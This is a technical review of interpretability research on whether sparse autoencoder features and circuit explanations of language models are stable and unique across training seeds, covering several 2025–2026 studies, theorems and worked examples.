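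## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds (since 2023)

Training a network on a prediction task determines its last layer only up to a linear map, so its predictions alone cannot show which directions are meaningful. Individual neurons are also unreliable, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Since 2023, researchers have looked for better directions in language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation vector of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Users often interpret each direction as one concept, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. If these directions are the concepts the language model uses, SAEs trained with different random seeds should find the same directions.

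### How an SAE works

For an activation vector x with N coordinates, an SAE computes

z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

Here W is the encoder matrix, z is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The dictionary D has K columns, one for each feature, and K is much larger than N. The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero. For example, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used 768 coordinates, 4,096 features and 40 non-zero entries per code. Training repeats four steps:

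1. Run the language model on text, without changing it, and collect the activations of one layer.
2. Compute W(x − b) for each activation. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries. A ReLU SAE keeps all the positive ones and adds a penalty on their sum.
3. Reconstruct the activation and adjust W, D and b to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².
4. Rescale every column of D to length one. Otherwise a ReLU SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the dictionary.

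### Why sparsity could fix the directions

Suppose a layer encodes many concepts as directions, and only one concept is present in each input. The activations then lie on lines through the origin, one for each concept. An SAE that allows one active feature per input (k = 1) can reconstruct them only if its dictionary contains the directions of those lines. If a second network's layer differs by a linear map, its activations also lie on lines, because linear maps send lines to lines. An SAE trained on the second network finds these new lines, so its dictionary is different, but the codes of the two SAEs agree up to order and scale.

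When each input contains two concepts, its activation lies on the plane spanned by their directions. The plane of concepts 1 and 2 meets the plane of concepts 1 and 3 in a line along the direction of concept 1. This resembles the argument for paired observations, where intersecting different sets of shared factors isolated a single factor.

Sparsity plays the same role here as non-Gaussianity does in linear ICA. However, basic ICA finds at most as many directions as there are coordinates, while an SAE is used to find many more. Sparsity is also an inductive bias, since it assumes that few concepts are present at a time. Every picture of a square has both a position and a half-width, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer these two factors to the edges.

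### When sparse codes are unique

Even with a known dictionary, a vector can have several sparse codes. Research on sparse coding, which predates SAEs, found a condition that rules this out, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero entries, where δ is small. In plain words, any s columns of the dictionary must be nearly perpendicular to each other, so that a reconstruction has almost the same length as its code.

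Suppose z and z′ each have k non-zero entries and reconstruct the same x exactly. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the property holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, the left inequality implies z = z′. If both codes only reconstruct x to within a distance ε, the same argument gives ‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ). An SAE that explains 89% of the variance typically has a reconstruction error of about a third of the activation's distance from the mean. With δ = 0.5, the two codes could then differ by about 0.9 times that distance, so the guarantee is weak at realistic reconstruction errors.

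Learned dictionaries can also violate the condition. If two columns have a cosine of 0.9, the code (1, −1) has squared length 2 but its reconstruction has squared length 0.2, so δ is at least 0.9. Such pairs can arise when a large dictionary contains several specific versions of one general feature. Because most SAEs allow no negative entries in the code, their dictionaries also often contain pairs of columns that point in nearly opposite directions, and a code that uses both equally has a reconstruction close to zero. The reconstruction error does not directly penalise either kind of pair. Checking the condition exhaustively is infeasible, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 columns out of 4,096.

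### Seeds and dictionary sizes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They matched the two SAEs' features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They called a feature shared if it had the same counterpart in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

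The two SAEs shared 42% of their features when trained on a layer of Pythia-160M with 32,768 features and 8 billion tokens of text. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Features without a counterpart were often easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

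The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They used a technique they call stitching to show that the lists are incomplete. They also trained SAEs on the decoder matrices of other SAEs, and found that features of a large SAE often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller one. Enlarging the dictionary therefore does not produce a final set of basic units. They suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for basic units with other methods.

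### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature without a counterpart in another run might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe the same part of the activations. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in that run.

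The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features from the codes, taking four times as many unstable features because they fire less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, so unstable features more often respond to spelling.

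Individual unstable features rarely reappear across runs, but together they span a similar subspace each time. The main directions of that subspace in one run accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for those of the first run. Some overlap would occur by chance because the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. The nearly equal fit is therefore better evidence of a shared subspace than the overlap itself.

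A three-dimensional example shows how features can change while their subspace stays the same. One SAE learns the three coordinate axes, and another learns

t₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, t₂ = (−1, 2, 2)/3, t₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3.

These vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so they span the same space as the axes. But the cosine between any tᵢ and any axis is either 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair reaches the threshold of 0.7 and the share of matched features is zero. With a threshold of 0.65, the share would be 100%.

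The activations determine whether training favours one of the two dictionaries. If only the first axis is active, as in x = (3, 0, 0), the coefficients on t₁, t₂ and t₃ are 2, −1 and 2. The second dictionary needs three active features instead of one, and a TopK SAE usually cannot use the negative coefficient, so training favours the axes. If all three axes are always active together, an activation might be (3, 3, 6), which has coefficients 2, 5 and 5 in the second dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly with three positive coefficients. When all the activations are like this, the objective has the same value for both dictionaries, and the initial weights determine which one the SAE learns.

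Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect in simulated data with 32 dimensions. They made 80 features with generic directions and 20 that lay in one plane, and activated eight at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features on almost every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though they stress that it does not prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

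The share of unstable features also depends on the SAE's design. With a ReLU SAE of similar sparsity, it fell to 0.3%, but explained variance fell from 89% to 83%. Gerasimov and colleagues made a TopK SAE more stable without this loss by building its initial dictionary from features that had recurred across many runs, which requires training several SAEs first.

### Why two studies disagree by a factor of twenty

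Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found far less agreement at the same threshold. They studied how SAE features change when a language model is pruned, meaning that some of its weights are set to zero. They trained three to five SAEs with different seeds for each condition, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched between seeds.

| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Borobia and colleagues |
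|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 9,216 to 18,432 |
| Active features per token | 64 | 64 |
| Tokens used for training | 1 billion | 1.5 million |
| Variance explained, unpruned model | 89% | 59% to 64% |
| Requirement for a match, besides a cosine of 0.7 | None | Each feature is the other's nearest neighbour |
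| Features matched between seeds | 75% on average | 1.1% to 3.9% |

The matching rules probably explain little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their rule with a one-to-one matching, the set of matched features hardly changed. The studies differ much more in how much they trained their SAEs. Borobia and colleagues used less than 1/600 as many tokens and reused each one many times, and their SAEs left over a third of the variance unexplained.

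Other results from Borobia and colleagues suggest that their SAEs stayed close to their initial weights. SAEs trained on a model and on a lightly pruned copy of it matched 50% to 80% of their features, and Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference between this and the agreement across seeds to pruning itself. But if SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds hardly agree, high agreement between different models is hard to explain unless both SAEs started from the same weights and kept much of them. This would also account for their main finding, that rarely active features survive pruning best, since such features receive few updates. Comparing one seed on the original model with another seed on the pruned copy would test this explanation.

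A shared seed can also produce misleading results in other studies. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had the same seed. They warn that this probably inflated the agreement another group had reported between features of neighbouring layers.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of data more directly by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9% for a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have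 stabilized.

These percentages do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. It is also unclear whether more data or more training steps caused the rise. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of steps fixed and used each activation once, but 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 of their batches, compared with 244,000 for the reference.

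More data would not remove all the instability. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features, but their theorem requires the best dictionary to be unique up to order. If the axes and the vectors t₁, t₂ and t₃ fit equally well, the tie remains even with unlimited data. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

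### The identifiable SAE

Song and colleagues (2025) argued in a position paper that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, and that TopK SAEs can already achieve them. Nelson and colleagues report that this argument rests on the average cosine between matched dictionary columns. In their own runs on Pythia-160M, that average was 0.81 for a TopK SAE with 4,096 features. This need not conflict with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, who used a dictionary eight times as large and a stricter measure. The average can also be 0.81 when many features match poorly, for example if 70% have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% have a cosine of 0.49.

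Nelson and colleagues add that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The vector (3, 2) equals 3 times the first plus 2 times the second, but also 2.98 times the third plus 0.75 times the fourth. Two encoders that share this dictionary can therefore reconstruct the vector equally well with entirely different active features. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary of this kind for any sparsity level of at least two, and prove that for every continuous encoder using it, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different features.

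The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist but does not show that training finds them. All the columns in its construction lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so the construction could fit real activations only if those activations lay close to such a subspace. The paper's claim that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries is based on experiments.

The condition that Nelson and colleagues propose in place of the restricted isometry property covers only combinations that occur in the data. For any two codes that the SAE actually produces, the columns active in either code must be nearly perpendicular. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. To measure it for a set S of columns, they compute

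R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the columns. For two columns with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so R is c². For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R is about 79/768 ≈ 0.10.

Their main theorem considers two SAEs that satisfy the condition and reconstruct almost every activation within a small error. The codes must also be varied enough that, for every feature, two independent codes sometimes share that feature and no other, and that every pair of features sometimes occurs in codes that have nothing in common. The two dictionaries and the two sets of codes then agree up to order, sign and an error that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean and found that another assumption, about how much the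 non-zero entries vary, was too weak, so they replaced it with a stronger one.

The ordinary TopK SAE was changed in three ways. AbsTopK, an existing method, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so one column can represent two opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on R. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the nearly linear encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

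On simulated data with random true directions, all three changes together raised the overlap between the active features of two runs from 0.11 for TopK to 0.997. This overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. AbsTopK alone reached an average cosine of 0.94 between the dictionaries but an overlap of only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes from the same dictionaries with a classical sparse coding algorithm, the overlap was 0.91. The dictionaries were thus stable, and the simple encoder caused most of the disagreement.

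The results on real activations were mixed. The table gives the figures for Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. Code distance is the length of the difference between two runs' codes, divided by the average length of a code.

| Model | SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active features | Code distance | Average cosine of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
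| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.836 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.862 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.846 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.807 |

With 40 active features per code, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 features, and 0.631 means they share about 31. On Pythia, AbsTopK alone gave the best agreement, and adding the new penalty reduced it. On DINOv2, the penalty improved agreement between the codes. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models, but its overlap was below that of the ordinary TopK SAE. Neither version of the iSAE therefore improved both reconstruction and every measure of agreement on real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation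 is the main remaining obstacle.

The penalty lowered R on Pythia as intended, from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions. But R is an average, whereas the theorem limits the worst case. Two columns with a cosine of 0.95 among 80 otherwise perpendicular ones raise R by only 0.02 but force δ to be at least 0.95. The reconstruction errors are also far from zero, so the theorem guarantees little for these SAEs.

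### Stable features and true features

Stability across seeds is a form of statistical identifiability. It is therefore necessary for recovering the true features, but it does not prove that an SAE has recovered them.

Sparsity can lead every run to learn the same wrong feature. Suppose a language model represents "starts with the letter L" by a direction d₁ and "lion" by a direction d₂, so the activation for the token "lion" is d₁ + d₂. A dictionary with the two true directions needs two active features to reconstruct this activation, while a dictionary whose "lion" feature is d₁ + d₂, rescaled, needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favors the second dictionary whatever the seed, and its "starts with L" feature stays inactive on "lion". Researchers call this feature absorption, and it would look stable in a comparison of seeds.

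Comparing seeds can still expose some features that look meaningful but reflect nothing the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. Reappearance across seeds is therefore stronger evidence than a plausible description that a feature reflects something the model learned.

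To conclude from agreement across seeds that SAEs have found the true features, one has to assume that the model's activations are sparse sums of concept directions and that the objective favours those directions over every alternative. The theorem on the identifiable SAE compares two trained SAEs with each other, and Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim to recover a particular true process.

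Another approach is to train on paired inputs, as was done with pictures for VAEs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), by Joshi and others, trains an SAE on the difference between the activations of two inputs, not on single activations. Only a few concepts need to change between the inputs, and the changes don't need labels. The paper proves that, if the model encodes concepts linearly, pairs with sufficiently varied changes identify the concepts up to order and scale.

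The squares example shows why activation differences can help. Suppose a network's last layer holds (p + r, r), where p is a square's position and r its half-width. Both vary in every picture, so the activations fill the plane and have no sparse structure for an SAE to find. If each pair of pictures differs in only one factor, the differences lie on two lines, with multiples of (1, 0) for changes in position and multiples of (1, 1) for changes in half-width. An SAE with one active feature must learn these two directions, and its code then shows which factor changed. If position and half-width always changed together in a fixed ratio, all the differences would lie on one line, and the SAE would learn a single feature for both.

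## Whether a network has one correct explanation (since 2025)

A stable set of features would not explain how a network turns an input into an answer. To explain this, researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simple algorithm that tracks the network's internal computation, and for the parts of the network that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an explanation is identifiable. They fixed the network, the behaviour to explain and the standard of evidence, and used networks small enough to list candidate explanations and count how many met the standard.

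### Circuits and causal alignment

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour on its own. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They then interpret the circuit by dividing each neuron's activation range into intervals that stand for the values of a variable, such as 0 and 1. An interpretation is consistent if translating the activations into these values and then applying a step of the algorithm gives the same result as running that step in the network and then translating.

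Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that act like its variables. An algorithm and a network are causally aligned if swapping values has the same effect in both. For example, XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes a ("at least one input is 1") and b ("the inputs are not both 1"), and returns 1 if both a and b are 1. To test whether a group of neurons plays the role of a, one can swap the values of a and of those neurons and check whether the effects match.

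1. Run the algorithm on the input (0, 0) and record that a = 0.
2. Run it on (1, 0), but set a to the recorded 0. The output changes from 1 to 0.
3. Run the network on both inputs, and copy the group's activations from the first run into the second.
4. Check whether the network's output also changes to 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree. An IIA of 1 for every variable means perfect alignment.

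### Thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which learned XOR from noisy inputs. They ran every possible circuit separately and tried to interpret the neurons of the successful ones as logic gates. They also tested two algorithms against many groups of neurons.

| Question | Result |
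|---|---|
| Is the circuit unique? | 85 circuits reproduce XOR without error |
| Does a circuit have one interpretation? | Each has 535.8 consistent interpretations on average |
| Does only one algorithm align with the network? | Both candidates align perfectly |
| Does an algorithm align with only one part of the network? | The two algorithms have 159 perfect alignments between them, and each has several |

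Most of these explanations are incompatible, meaning that they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit with two neurons in each hidden layer. The reported boundaries between 0 and 1 imply that neuron 1's activation is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when only one input is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. An interpretation has to reduce these three levels to two values. A cut at −0.003 makes neuron 1 mean "the inputs are not both 1", while a cut at 0.321 makes it mean "neither input is 1". Neuron 2 has three levels in the same order, so either neuron can take either meaning.

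| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not both 1 | Neither is 1 | Inputs are equal | Not both 1 | Opposite of neuron 3 |
| B | Neither is 1 | Not both 1 | Inputs are equal | Not both 1 | Opposite of neuron 3 |
| C | Not both 1 | Neither is 1 | Both are 1 | Exactly one is 1 | Copy of neuron 4 |

Interpretations A and B swap the roles of neurons 1 and 2. In C, neuron 4 computes XOR and the output copies it, whereas in A the output doesn't use neuron 4.

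The count of 24 exaggerates the disagreement, though. The list contains only six different assignments of meanings to the four hidden neurons. The other differences are in which logic gate combines two neurons, and those gates agree on every combination of values that the inputs produce. An experiment could settle some of these differences. For example, one variant of A outputs 1 only if neuron 4 is 1. Forcing neuron 4 to 0 when exactly one input is 1 would distinguish this variant from A, but the consistency criterion includes no such test. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because IIA does test interventions.

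In further experiments, Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

More freedom in the alignment makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allows any function to translate between activations and variables, and proves that under mild conditions every algorithm then aligns perfectly with every network. If a layer gives each input a different activation, the activation determines the input, so a flexible enough function can compute any variable from it. In experiments, the IIA was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025)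 discusses what this means for philosophical accounts of computation, since saying that a network implements a particular algorithm is uninformative if it implements all of them. As with nonlinear ICA, the claim becomes informative only if one restricts the allowed functions, for example to linear ones, and has a reason to believe the restriction.

### Larger networks

Language models are much larger than these networks, which should add explanations, but they also perform many tasks at once, which could reduce them. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale must show why.

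Tests on pretrained language models suggest that a network can have more than one correct explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, a sparse set of connections that performs the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 searches without the penalty, the circuits averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

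A stricter standard reduces the variety of circuits found. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to score the right name above the wrong one, then to reproduce GPT-2's whole next-token distribution. The lowest overlap between two runs was 6% under the looser requirement and 34% under the stricter one.

Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models, using tokens from different frequency bands in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other bands as on its own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference,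 Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests separated the two mechanisms. The search method probably drops different redundant connections each time, so the list of connections can vary more than the computation does.

Choosing the smallest circuit sometimes gives a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues doubted this approach because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation, and because size did not single out an explanation in their networks. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) tested which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the answer in the same name-completion task. In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair of heads was enough, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. This result depends on the threshold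 for how often swapping the heads' activations must change the answer, and with a stricter threshold some of the five models also needed three heads.

He and colleagues also tested claims that do not require uniqueness, such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer", which remains true if a second set of heads works too. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, with a controlled error rate.

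### When uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts behaviour or lets people change it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish pragmatic research, which aims at success on practical tasks, from ambitious research, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding. Researchers can test the pragmatic reply by asking when two equally good explanations would lead to different decisions.

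The choice between two error-free circuits does not matter for predicting the network's answers to inputs like those already tested, because both circuits give the same answers. The choice also matters little for changing a single answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question and model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks for the intermediate answer, in this example "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. Someone who only wants that change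 can use either subset, though Yavuz did not compare their side effects on other questions.

Removing a behaviour is different, because an alternative route may remain. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections in GPT-2 that completes 86.7% of the sentences correctly. Deleting any one of them left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. Deleting one part of a real circuit could therefore change almost nothing. It may also damage other behaviours, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between unrelated tasks.

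Explanations that work equally well on the tested inputs can also differ on new ones, so the choice between them matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another.

Disagreement matters most when the explanation itself has to be delivered, as under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings and converted each circuit into a standard statement about the system. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% in late layers. Two statements disagreed 73.2% of the time, or 27.1% when Mahale compared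 only the location and only circuits of the same size. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, so some of the disagreement involves circuits that hardly performed the task. The study also covers only one model and one task. Still, an auditor who received one such statement could not rely on a second analyst to confirm it.

### The ladder of evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply to the pragmatic view by arguing that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail elsewhere. They propose matching each claim to its evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has rungs for observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests, which a jailbreak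 prompt can get around.

| Evidence | Experiment | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Predict from a layer's activations whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace the layer's activations and compare refusal rates | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
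| Counterfactual | Take one successful jailbreak and find the change in activations that would have caused refusal | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

Observing a layer cannot rule out that an earlier layer encodes something else, such as violent words, that affects both this layer and the refusal. Intervening on the layer can rule this out, but the result depends on the kind of intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

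Intervention results are usually averages, which can hide what happens on single prompts. A model may refuse half the prompts both before and after an intervention even if every individual answer has changed. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because one must specify what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and change one activation, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To check that a model "would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", one must know which change in activations corresponds to recognising harm and to nothing else, and this requires an identified representation.

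Uniqueness must be shown separately at every rung. Joshi and colleagues note that activation patching, which copies activations between runs, can show that a set of components is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that it is necessary or the only such set. They also argue that steering requires identifying only the right block of coordinates, while editing a single piece of knowledge may require identifying individual coordinates.

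He and colleagues give a general condition for when more experiments help. A claim can be certified only if the available experiments distinguish the true mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. They construct two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have exactly the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay, so repeating trials at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

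Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the reported method supports. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without intending a causal claim, so these are possible mismatches rather than proven errors.
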